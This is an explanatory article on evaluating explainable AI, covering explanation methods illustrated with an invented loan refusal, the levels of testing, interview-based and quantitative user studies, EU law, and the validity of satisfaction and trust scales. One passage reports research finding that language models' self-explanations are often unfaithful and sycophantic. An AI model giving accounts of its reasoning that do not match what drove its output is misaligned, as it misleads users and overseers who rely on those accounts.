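# Evaluating explainable AI with interviews, thematic analysis and mixed methods

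## Explanations of AI decisions and the ways of testing them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that develops ways of explaining what AI models do. An explanation describes why a model gave a certain output or how it behaves in general, and it can be a chart, a rule, an example or a few sentences of text. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define it as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour "in human-understandable terms". By that definition, a mathematically sound method can still fail to explain a model if people do not understand its output. To find out when this happens, researchers have borrowed methods from the social sciences, chiefly interviews and the systematic analysis of what people say in them.

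### What a classifier is and why it is hard to read

A classifier is a computer model that assigns cases to classes. It might label an email as spam or not spam, a mushroom as edible or poisonous, or a loan applicant as likely or unlikely to repay. Engineers give a learning algorithm many past cases with known outcomes, such as old loans marked as repaid or unpaid, rather than writing the model's rules by hand. The algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs closely match those outcomes. The trained model then produces outputs for new cases, often as probabilities.

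Some classifiers are easy to read, such as a small decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that fits on a page and that anyone can follow. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such "white-box" models with "black-box" ones, which are often more accurate but have no structure that a user could interpret. Black-box models are hard to interpret mostly because of their size. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses a loan model made of 400 decision trees, and a neural network can contain millions of interdependent variables (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*). Developers can print every number in such a model and still not know why one applicant got a low score.

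A high accuracy score does not show that a model works for sensible reasons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of the test messages right. An explanation of one output showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the message headers, so it would have been of little use on text from other sources.

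### One refused loan, five explanations

Anna, an invented applicant, asks a bank for a loan of 8,000. She earns 2,100 a month, has 5,000 in other debts, made one late payment in the past year and has held the same job for eight years. The bank's classifier estimates her chance of repaying at 52%. The bank refuses the loan because it requires at least 60%. Anna is a lay user because the output affects her and she has no training in machine learning, though she knows her own finances better than anyone at the bank.

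**Feature attribution** splits the output into contributions from the individual facts about her, which machine-learning researchers call features. The best-known version is SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It starts from a base value, here the average output for all applicants, say 70%, and adds or subtracts percentage points until it arrives at Anna's figure:

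70 (average) − 9 (income) − 8 (late payment) − 6 (other debts) + 5 (years in job) = 52

The general formula is f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ, where f(x) is the output for this case, φ₀ is the base value and each other φ is the contribution of one feature. The contributions are Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Suppose the model starts with no information about Anna and receives her features one at a time. If her income comes first, the expected output might drop by 10 points. If it comes after the late payment, which already indicates similar trouble, the output might drop by only 8. SHAP averages the change over every possible order (24 orders for four features), which gives the −9 for income.

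Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of contributions has three properties together: the contributions sum exactly to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature whose influence grows never gets a smaller share. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that this set is unique only after someone has chosen how to compute the output when some features are unknown. One can fill in Anna's income from applicants in general, or only from applicants who resemble her in other respects, and the two can give different charts. The contributions also depend on the base value, which *The Explanation Game* (2019) notes is typically an average output but may be the output for some other baseline. Against a base of 80, Anna's contributions would have to add up to −28 instead of −18. A lay user who reads "income: −9" is unlikely to guess that the number is a comparison, or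 to know which applicants Anna is being compared with.

LIME, introduced in a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and his co-authors, also produces a list of weighted features. It makes many altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The sum approximates the model near Anna's case but may be badly wrong for an applicant with ten times her income. Even for Anna, it may not equal her 52% exactly.

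**A rule** states conditions that are enough, or almost enough, to produce the output. The *Anchors* method starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. For Anna, "income under 2,200" might lead to refusal in 81% of the altered applications that meet it, which is too few. Adding "and a late payment in the past year" raises the share to 96%, above the 95% that the method's inventors required, so the search stops. They call this share the rule's precision. The rule's coverage is the proportion of all sampled cases to which it applies. Using the method on real data from the Lending Club website, they found that a credit score of 649 or less was sufficient for the output "bad loan". Rules have a clear boundary, which weighted lists lack, so an applicant who earns 2,300 can tell that Anna's rule does not apply to her.

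**A counterfactual** describes a change that would have reversed the decision: "With 300 more in monthly income, the bank would have accepted you." It can be found without knowing how the model works internally, by varying the inputs and watching the output. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals to help people like Anna understand a decision, have grounds to contest it, and see what to change next time. One decision usually has several true counterfactuals. Anna might also have succeeded with a smaller loan, or with half her debts paid off, and the smallest numerical change is not always the easiest to make. Some counterfactuals combine changes. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) gives the example of a refusal that a higher income and a higher account balance would together have reversed.

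**A similar example** points to a past case, such as "An earlier customer with an income of 2,050, one late payment and seven years in the same job did not repay." In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) tested explanations that cited the training case most similar to the one being decided. This type of explanation gives no weights or thresholds, so Anna has to work out for herself which similarity mattered.

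**A language model's own account** is the newest kind of explanation. If the bank had used a language model to assess the application, it could ask the model for its reasons and get an answer such as "The income is low for a loan of this size, and there was a recent late payment." This reads better than any of the other four kinds. But the model generates the explanation as it generates any other text, so the stated reasons are not guaranteed to be the ones that led to the decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches what drives the model's output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the faithfulness of such accounts is questionable, partly because language models tend to tell users what they want to hear.

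The experimental results are mixed. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models to predict a person's income bracket from age and education, and then to suggest a change that would have reversed the prediction. The suggested changes reversed it 97% of the time, but they were rarely the smallest that would work. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the suggestions reversed the prediction only 36% of the time. In Anna's case, a model might tell her that 3,000 more a month would have been enough, which is true but doesn't help her, or that 50 more would have been enough, which is false.

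Later work gives more support to models' explanations of their own decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether observers could better predict a model's answer to a slightly different case after reading its explanation. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the observers' errors. However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. For instance, GPT-5.2 justified letting a car run over four men by a principle of not intervening, but chose to intervene when the sexes were swapped. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that when they told models to name the key evidence before editing a text, the edits matched human reasoning more closely but the model's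 own behaviour less closely. An explanation may therefore look right to a person because of how the request was worded.

### Three levels of testing

All five explanations of Anna's refusal are local, meaning that each explains one output. A global explanation would describe the model's behaviour across all applicants, which matters more to someone looking for bias. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) drew this distinction and supplied the classification of tests that the field still uses. The classification has three levels, which differ in who takes part and what they do.

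**Tests without people**, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call functionally-grounded, replace human judgement with a measurable property. A researcher can count the conditions in Anna's rule, or add 300 to her income and see whether the output crosses 60%. The 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues also belongs here, since its "observers" were five other language models. Such tests are inexpensive and repeatable, and they are the right way to establish that an explanation is faithful to the model. Anna cannot judge this because she sees only the explanation and the decision. If the explanation seems odd to her, it may be wrong, or the model may actually behave oddly. But a test without people cannot establish that anyone understands the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept a property such as brevity as a substitute mainly where earlier studies with people have shown that it helps.

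Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with **people on simplified tasks**. Participants, often lay people recruited online, may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a new case, or say what would have to change to alter that output. In the loan example, researchers could show a hundred volunteers Anna's rule and ask whether the bank's model would refuse Ben, who earns 2,000 and also paid late. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a similar test for *Anchors* and found that people predicted a model's behaviour more accurately, and with less effort, from rules than from weighted lists. Such tests are good evidence of what people can correctly infer about the model, but much weaker evidence of how they make decisions, because the task obliges participants to study an explanation that they might ignore in ordinary life. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can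 Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that people preferred different explanations when predicting an AI's verdict than when deciding for themselves.

**Application-grounded tests** study real users on real tasks. Doctors diagnose patients, or loan officers decide on applications, with and without the explanation, and the researcher checks whether the explanation helps them catch more errors or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. Only tests at this level show directly that an explanation helps people do what they have reason to do. They are also slow and expensive, and an explanation that helps loan officers at one bank may not help radiologists, or even loan officers at another bank.

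Anna has a real task, because she must decide whether to appeal, save or go elsewhere. But Doshi-Velez and Kim reserve this level for domain experts, people with professional knowledge of the subject, and place lay people in the simplified experiments. Buçinca and colleagues sensibly widen the category to anyone for whom the system is intended, expert or not. Under this definition, researchers would test Anna's explanation by following refused applicants and finding out what they did next, which is much harder than paying volunteers to guess about Ben.

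Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that researchers match their claims to the type of test they ran. Counting the conditions in a rule only supports the claim that the rule is short. To claim that the rule is clear, researchers need to test it with readers, and to claim that it helps, they need to test it with readers who have a decision to make.

### Numbers, words and two meanings of "qualitative"

Tests with people can yield quantitative data, qualitative data, or both in one session. Johs and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative Investigation in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, broadly describe quantitative data as typically numerical and qualitative data as typically non-numerical. If Anna rates her explanation 2 out of 5, or answers seven of ten questions about the model correctly, the result is quantitative. If she says she cannot see what her job has to do with the decision, her remark is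 qualitative.

Computer scientists and social scientists use the word "qualitative" differently, which causes confusion. In a machine-learning paper, a "qualitative evaluation" is often a page of selected outputs, such as photographs with a coloured overlay marking the regions that mattered to the model, and a comment that they look reasonable. It need not involve any participants. Nauta and colleagues call this anecdotal evidence, and found that one in three of the papers they reviewed relied on it alone. Researchers may have picked the best examples, and even typical ones can mislead. Nauta and colleagues cite an experiment in which such overlays closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in any picture and contains no information about the model. Anyone who saw a bird's outline highlighted would still have thought the explanation was successful.

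Qualitative research in the social sciences studies what people mean and experience, and has its own methods for collecting and analysing evidence. In an interview, a researcher questions a participant, usually from a prepared guide that allows follow-up on unexpected answers. In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking as they do a task. Thematic analysis is a family of procedures for labelling passages of the transcripts and developing from them patterns of meaning, or themes, that answer the research question. In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024) used all three methods to evaluate SHAP, LIME, Anchors and counterfactuals with 39 participants.

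Binns and colleagues asked 19 people to think aloud about automated decisions, including loan refusals, and to rate each one for fairness. One participant read a feature attribution in which existing debts counted for minus 7, and agreed that the debts were relevant but found the figure "kinda out of proportion". Another person might give the same low rating because they think a bank should not ask about debts at all, and researchers could not distinguish the two objections from the ratings alone.

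## Why researchers turned to the social sciences

Researchers in explainable AI have borrowed from the social sciences both theories about how people explain things to each other and methods for finding out what particular people understand, want and do. The two are easy to confuse. A theory might lead the bank's designers to expect that Anna will ask why the bank refused her but accepted someone like her. To learn whether their explanation answers her question, they have to study people in her position.

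### Theories of how people explain

Much of the theory reached computer scientists through one review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017). Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and picked out four findings that he believed most AI researchers did not know.

People's why-questions are contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of another, which Miller calls the foil. He imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles and other arthropods. If someone asks why it labelled a picture a spider, "It has eight legs" is a good answer if they expected a beetle, which has six, but not if they expected an octopus. Similarly, if Anna's colleague earns the same salary and got a loan, "income: −9" may be true of the model without explaining why Anna didn't get one.

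Explanations are also selective. People rarely expect a full list of causes. They offer one or two, tending to choose ones that were unusual or that somebody could have controlled. A human loan officer would probably mention Anna's late payment first, although her income counted for slightly more in the model. Miller adds that statistics alone tend to leave people unsatisfied. If Anna is told that 96% of applications like hers fail, she will still want to know why.

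Finally, explanations are social. The explainer adapts to what the listener already seems to know, and the listener can ask follow-up questions. Miller draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, whose rules of conversation include saying only what one believes, only what is relevant and no more than is needed. None of the five explanations in Anna's case allows this kind of exchange unless someone builds a dialogue around it.

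Experiments support much of this. In one that Miller describes, researchers tracked people's eyes while they made causal judgements about two colliding balls. Participants looked along the path a ball would have taken without the collision, which suggests that they were comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. But the experiments concern everyday events and explanations between people. When a designer applies the findings to a credit model, they are hypotheses about what users will find helpful that still need testing.

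Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, cite research in which people preferred simpler explanations to more probable ones, more strongly than the evidence justified. A designer who copies these preferences could therefore produce explanations that people accept too easily.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

The same paper by Miller and his two co-authors is better known for its accusation that most AI researchers were building explanations for themselves instead of for the intended users. The idea came from the software designer Alan Cooper, who argued that software is hard to use because programmers make the design decisions and end up designing for themselves. People who know a model thoroughly are poorly placed to judge what will make sense to Anna.

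To check the charge, Miller and colleagues reviewed the 23 papers that members of the field had suggested for the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. They excluded one survey of psychology and five other papers they judged off topic. Of the remaining 17, 11 cited no research on how people explain things, four cited some, one built on it, and one could not be classified. Fourteen of the 17 presented something that could have been tested, and four of those had used data from studies with people.

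This is a very small sample, as they acknowledged. It also shows that researchers can borrow methods from the social sciences without borrowing theories. The 2016 paper that introduced LIME scored zero for its use of social science, yet it reported several experiments with people, which Miller and colleagues praised.

Nauta and colleagues later made a larger count, covering 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method at twelve major AI and data conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 22% included a user study. Only 23% of those studies involved domain experts, or about one paper in twenty overall. The share of papers with a user study stayed near 20% from year to year, while the share with some quantitative evaluation rose slightly. None of the twelve conferences specialises in human-computer interaction, where user studies are routine, so the share with a user study could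 be higher across the whole field.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had a term for human evaluation in the title or abstract. The team read those 253, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 included some kind of study with people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

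The 0.7% is probably far too low because of how the second search worked. It required a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The terms did not include "participants" or "user study", perhaps the most common name for this kind of research. A paper whose abstract reported that "20 doctors took part in a study" would have been excluded before anyone read it. The search also left out workshop papers. As Suh and colleagues point out, the 18,254 also include papers that use explanation methods to make scientific discoveries and don't claim to help lay users.

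Reviewers who read every paper in a sample get much higher figures: 22% for Nauta and colleagues, four in 14 for Miller and colleagues, and eight in 25 in a review of explanations for reinforcement learning that Suh and colleagues cite. (Suh and colleagues write that none of the papers in the 2017 survey had empirical testing, but its appendix marks five, one of them off topic.) Suh and colleagues argue that even if their search had missed nine out of ten studies, their figure would only rise to 7%. That may be so, but their search gives only a minimum. The safest conclusion is that most papers proposing explanations do not test them on people, though nobody knows the exact share.

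The studies that do exist are often weak. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues confirmed, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many used students in place of pilots or doctors. Many asked little more than whether participants found the output explainable, or compared the new method with an obviously bad alternative. Eleven of the 253 papers cited Miller and colleagues' complaint about the lack of human testing, but five of those did no human testing themselves.

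### What the qualitative studies left out

Johs and colleagues, who work in information science, examined how well explainable AI researchers used the qualitative methods they borrowed. They collected 22 papers, mainly from AI and computer science venues, in which a user study produced some qualitative data. Eighteen used what Johs and colleagues call a questionnaire task, in which participants type answers to open questions as part of an experiment. Six used interviews, and two of those also used a questionnaire task. None used focus groups, in which several participants discuss a topic together, or observation, in which the researcher watches people at work.

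The lack of observation matters because people do not always mention what they do, and may not be aware of it. A loan officer might say in a typed answer that she reads every explanation, but a researcher sitting beside her might see her close the window after two seconds.

The papers also gave few details about their methods. Three of the six interview papers did not state whether the questions were fixed in advance, flexible or entirely open. This matters because fixed questions make answers easy to compare, while flexible ones let participants raise matters that the researcher had not thought of. Fourteen of the 22 papers described no procedure for analysing what people had said, and three more mentioned coding, the labelling of passages in a transcript, without explaining how it was done. Only one named thematic analysis. If a paper reports that "users found the explanations confusing"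 but describes no procedure, a reader cannot tell whether most participants held that view or only a few whose remarks the researcher remembered best.

Johs and colleagues did not attempt a complete review and left out think-aloud sessions and diaries as out of scope, so the record up to 2020 was a little better than their table suggests. They ask researchers to state the type of interview, give the main questions, and present data that contradict their findings as well as data that support them. Their main advice is for computer scientists to work with social scientists, who already know how to design such studies and analyse the results.

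### The case for formal tests first

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) disagree that testing on people is what explainable AI most lacks. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, they argue that the field lacks a definition of what makes an explanation correct, and that human judgement cannot make up for this.

Their argument starts from features that improve a model's predictions without carrying any information about the outcome, known as suppressor variables. One of their examples is a disease that is linked to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure has a normal level that depends on age, so a good model has to correct each reading for the patient's age. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a healthy person's blood pressure is 100 plus half their age, and that the disease adds 20. The best model is then:

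score = blood pressure − 0.5 × age − 100

The score is 20 for every ill patient and 0 for every healthy one. Age has a weight of −0.5 even though old and young people are equally likely to be ill. If the average patient is 50 and SHAP fills in unknown features from patients in general, its chart will show "age: −10" for a 70-year-old.

One doctor may look at that chart and wrongly conclude that old age protects against the disease. Another, who knows that age has nothing to do with this disease, may wrongly conclude that the model is broken. Neither can discover the mistake by studying the chart more carefully, because its arithmetic is right. They need to know how age, blood pressure and the disease depend on each other, which the chart does not show.

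Haufe and colleagues turn this into a formal requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it assigns importance to a feature only when that feature is statistically associated with the outcome. If eⱼ is the importance of feature xⱼ and y is the outcome, then eⱼ ≠ 0 must imply that xⱼ and y are not independent. SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals all lack the property, as do the weights of simple linear models, which many researchers regard as readable without any explanation.

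Asking people does not solve the problem, and it can make things worse. An expert may reject a correct explanation because the model has found a pattern that nobody knew about. She may accept a wrong one because it agrees with what she already thinks, and become more confident in a false belief. Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies in which explanations did not help people and models perform better together, and one in which people accepted the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

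Nauta and colleagues collect further objections to user studies from the literature. These studies favour methods that give simple explanations matching people's expectations over methods that may reflect the model more closely. Their results are hard to replicate. The studies are also slow to run, and a small change in a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations to test. Many recruit participants through online crowd platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which critics accuse of paying workers poorly.

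Researchers can instead build artificial data in which they know which features matter, then check whether a method finds them. One group did this by adding synthetic lesions to brain scans. They then knew exactly which part of each image a correct explanation should highlight, whereas a panel of radiologists could not be as certain about ordinary scans.

### Why a correct explanation may still fail

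Haufe and colleagues are right that users cannot certify that an explanation is true, and it is a mistake to treat users' approval as evidence of correctness. But a true explanation may be of no use to anyone. For example, the bank could send Anna all 400 decision trees of a model like the loan model in the *Anchors* paper, and every line would be accurate. Suh and colleagues compare an explanation to a signal whose sender has to confirm that someone received it and understood it correctly. Short sentences and plain words do not guarantee that the reader will understand. Suh and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts were far too confident that they understood explanation methods they had helped to design.

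The studies in which explanations failed to improve decisions also support this reply, although Haufe and colleagues use them to argue against relying on human judgement. Researchers found those failures, which a formal test would have missed, by giving people explanations and watching what happened.

A deeper difficulty is that "correct" can mean different things. The doctor wants to learn about the disease, so a chart that gives weight to an irrelevant feature misleads her. Anna wants to know what would have changed the bank's decision. If 300 more in monthly income would have taken her over the threshold, telling her so is accurate and useful, even if the extra income would not have made her more likely to repay. Haufe and colleagues accept that counterfactuals can be informative about a model's output and object only when people apply them to the real-world outcome. Researchers therefore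 have to know what a person needs from an explanation before they can formally define correctness.

Haufe and colleagues propose a six-step process that starts with finding out what users and other affected people need to know, through interviews, questionnaires and panels from several disciplines. Researchers then define the problem formally, design a method, analyse it mathematically, test it on data with known answers and improve its other qualities. Haufe and colleagues also concede that it cannot be shown mathematically whether a formal definition matches what people wanted. There is therefore less of a dispute than their title suggests. However, the process lacks a final step in which someone checks whether the finished explanation helped.

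Stumpf, Teso and Daly report in *Explainability in Focus* on a 2025 seminar that reached a similar compromise. The participants wanted researchers to verify that an explanation is technically sound before testing its quality with users. This order is sensible because a user study of an unsound explanation may show only that people have understood something false. Miller and colleagues did not demand human experiments in every paper either, and they accepted substitutes, especially early in a method's development. But researchers need to talk to users before the technical check as well as after it, or they may verify explanations that don't answer users' questions.

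### What European law requires

Companies also have a legal reason to find out whether lay people understand explanations. In the leading European case, the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but an Austrian court ruled that the firm had not provided the information the GDPR requires.

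An expert appointed by a court in Vienna proposed a minimum disclosure: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value given to CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. Someone with the right training could have used this information to check the calculation. The Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice what would be enough, and it answered in February 2025 in case C-203/22.

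According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on its ruling, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. Telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result could be appropriate, and this is very close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judgment, as quoted by the German data protection site datenschutz-notizen, requires a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form".

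Both sides of the argument about formal tests can cite this ruling. The description must cover what the company "actually applied" and the person must be able to understand it, so an attractive but false explanation fails, as does a correct formula that means nothing to her. The Court did not order companies to carry out user studies, and a judge may simply read the explanation and decide. But whether people like CK can understand an explanation is a factual question, and a judge who has read many expert reports may be no better than an engineer at guessing how they will interpret "income: −9".

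CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report by a lawyer and a computer scientist for a European policy institute, warned that GDPR disclosures can become a box-ticking exercise with little relation to how people think. It recommended judging whether an explanation is meaningful by its purpose and audience, using tools such as interviews and questionnaires.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a related right. People significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems, including credit scoring systems, can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if they consider the effect harmful. The GDPR right that CK used applies to fully automated decisions, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions a human makes using the system's output.

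Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is now less clear whether it does. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, that postpones the obligations for many high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter of the Act that contains those obligations, which suggests that it may already apply. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in that chapter. The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes as still under negotiation. If an applicant like Anna lives in the EU and no human took part in the bank's decision, the 2025 ruling is more reliable for her than Article 86.

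## What scores from users measure, and where they mislead

Suppose the bank wants to know whether its explanations help Anna and the other people it refuses. The cheapest method is to show them a few statements and ask how strongly they agree. The bank could also give them a short test or track what they do next. All of these methods produce user metrics, which are numbers obtained from people in a study. These numbers can measure at least six different outcomes, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on another, yet researchers often treat any of them as a measure of how good an explanation is.

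### Six outcomes and how researchers measure them

Satisfaction is how good a person says the explanation is. The best-known questionnaire for measuring it is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues published in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). People rate eight statements, such as "This explanation of how the [tool] works is satisfying," from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Researchers still use the scale, and every participant in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) filled in a version.

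Felt understanding is how well people believe they understand the model. Buçinca and colleagues measured it by asking people to rate the statement "I understand how the AI made this recommendation." Felt understanding overlaps with satisfaction, which Hoffman and colleagues define as the degree to which users feel they understand the system.

Comprehension is what people can correctly say or infer about the model after seeing the explanation. Measuring it takes questions with right and wrong answers, such as whether the bank's model would refuse Ben. Hoffman and colleagues recommend also asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it. People's reasons can show when a correct prediction came from a mistaken idea of the model.

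*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) defines trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The most widely used measure of trust is a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. Seven of its 12 statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive."

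Reliance is whether people act on the model's output, regardless of whether they say they trust it. Researchers need to measure both how often people follow the model when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. If a loan officer sees 20 recommendations, 15 of them right, and follows all 20, her rates of correct and incorrect reliance are both 100%. In a typical task, people answer a question such as "Is 30% or more of the nutrients on this plate fat?" with the AI's answer displayed beside it. Some researchers record people's answers before and after they see the AI's, because a person who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer alone.

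An explanation is useful if it helps people do something they have reason to do, such as catch an error, contest a decision or choose an action. The satisfaction scale includes the statement that the explanation "is useful to my goals", but agreement shows only that people think it is useful. To measure usefulness itself, researchers need an application-grounded test, which compares how well people do a real task with and without the explanation.

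Hoffman and colleagues hypothesise that satisfying explanations help people form a good idea of how the system works, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. If that were reliably true, a bank could use the eight statements instead of the more expensive comparison.

### How well the scales measure what they are meant to measure

A scale has construct validity if it measures the intended concept and covers its different aspects. Researchers often report reliability instead, which is easier to establish. Cronbach's alpha, a common index of reliability, is high when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. It would also be high for eight statements that all measured whether people liked the screen's colours, even if the scale was meant to measure something else.

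The Explanation Satisfaction Scale has a good alpha of 0.86, but there is little evidence for its validity. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers to mark nine draft statements as essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Most of the raters were computer scientists, researchers or research managers. Average agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 across groups of raters, against a recommended minimum of 0.50. The team dropped one statement, about irrelevant details, because many raters found it confusing.

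Eight students and junior researchers at the institute where some of the team worked then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of things such as cruise control. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. They scored 30.00 on average and the good ones 42.75, a large difference but only marginally significant with so few people. The published scale has eight statements rated from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 40, so the volunteers cannot have used it with its usual scoring. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale is valid. Their results suggest that it can separate a decent explanation from a very poor one, but the team did not check whether people who gave higher scores had understood more.

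Later changes to the scale make results harder to compare. The draft that the 35 researchers judged began "I understand this explanation", whereas *Features of Explainability* (2022) has "From the explanation, I understand how the app works." Anna could agree with the draft statement because she understands every word of a sentence about her income, but disagree with the 2022 statement. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) uses seven almost identical statements under the name "Explainability Scale" and describes them as assessing perceived correctness, among other qualities. The same answer therefore counts as satisfaction in one paper and as a judgement of the explanation's quality in another.

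Scharowski and colleagues tested the trust scale much more thoroughly. They showed 1,485 people in the United States two videos each, one of an AI system working well and one of a system failing. The systems were a self-driving car and a chatbot. In the failures, the car appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the chatbot gave wrong answers, such as saying that the sky is brown. After each video, people responded to the scale's 12 statements.

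The scale's inventors had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension, so many researchers reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12 ratings. The new data did not fit that model. A model with separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, though it still missed one of the team's three targets for fit. The two scores correlated at −0.70, so people who trusted a system more usually, but not always, distrusted it less.

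Averaging answers about trust and distrust into one score, with the distrust answers reversed, can make very different users look alike. On a 7-point scale, someone who answers 1 to every statement, neither trusting nor distrusting the system, scores 3.5. Someone who answers 6 to every statement, feeling both strongly, scores 4.3, so both people appear to have moderate trust.

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of the studies using this scale reword it, and few researchers recheck it afterwards. Some also drop statements. For example, *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used a German version of a trust-in-automation scale without its statement about security.

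Asking users to rate more qualities does not necessarily make the scores more informative. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, analysed data from 206 people who rated 30 counterfactuals on overall satisfaction and seven separate qualities. Ratings of feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust and fairness rose and fell together. This would happen if explanations that are good in one way tend to be good in others, but also if people form one general impression and rate every quality to match it.

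### One average, opposite complaints

In an invented example, the bank shows one group of refused applicants a SHAP chart of their own case and another group a counterfactual about their income. Both groups fill in the satisfaction scale, with these average ratings:

| Statement, shortened | Chart | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| I understand how the model works | 2 | 3 |
| The explanation is satisfying | 2 | 2 |
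| It has sufficient detail | 4 | 1 |
| It seems complete | 4 | 1 |
| It tells me how to use the model | 1 | 4 |
| It is useful to my goals | 1 | 4 |
| It shows me how accurate the model is | 3 | 2 |
| It lets me judge when to trust the model | 3 | 3 |
| **Average** | **2.5** | **2.5** |

In the separate ratings, people found the chart thorough but of no practical use, and the counterfactual practical but lacking in information. The averages alone would make the two explanations look equally poor. The bank should make the chart easier to act on and add information to the counterfactual.

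Even the separate ratings do not explain everything. Both explanations got 2 for being satisfying, but the applicants may have had quite different objections.

### Explanations with nothing in them

A direct way to test satisfaction scores is to give people an explanation with no content and see whether they notice. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues found that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience, and called such information "placebic". A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but contains nothing new.

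Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, divided 189 people in the United States into three equal groups and asked them to decide when imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them, so the best age depends partly on how long a person lives. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best ages after each. One group got no explanations, and another got placebic ones, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run." The third got what the researchers call actionable explanations, such as "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later", along with the reason that filing later would increase monthly payments.

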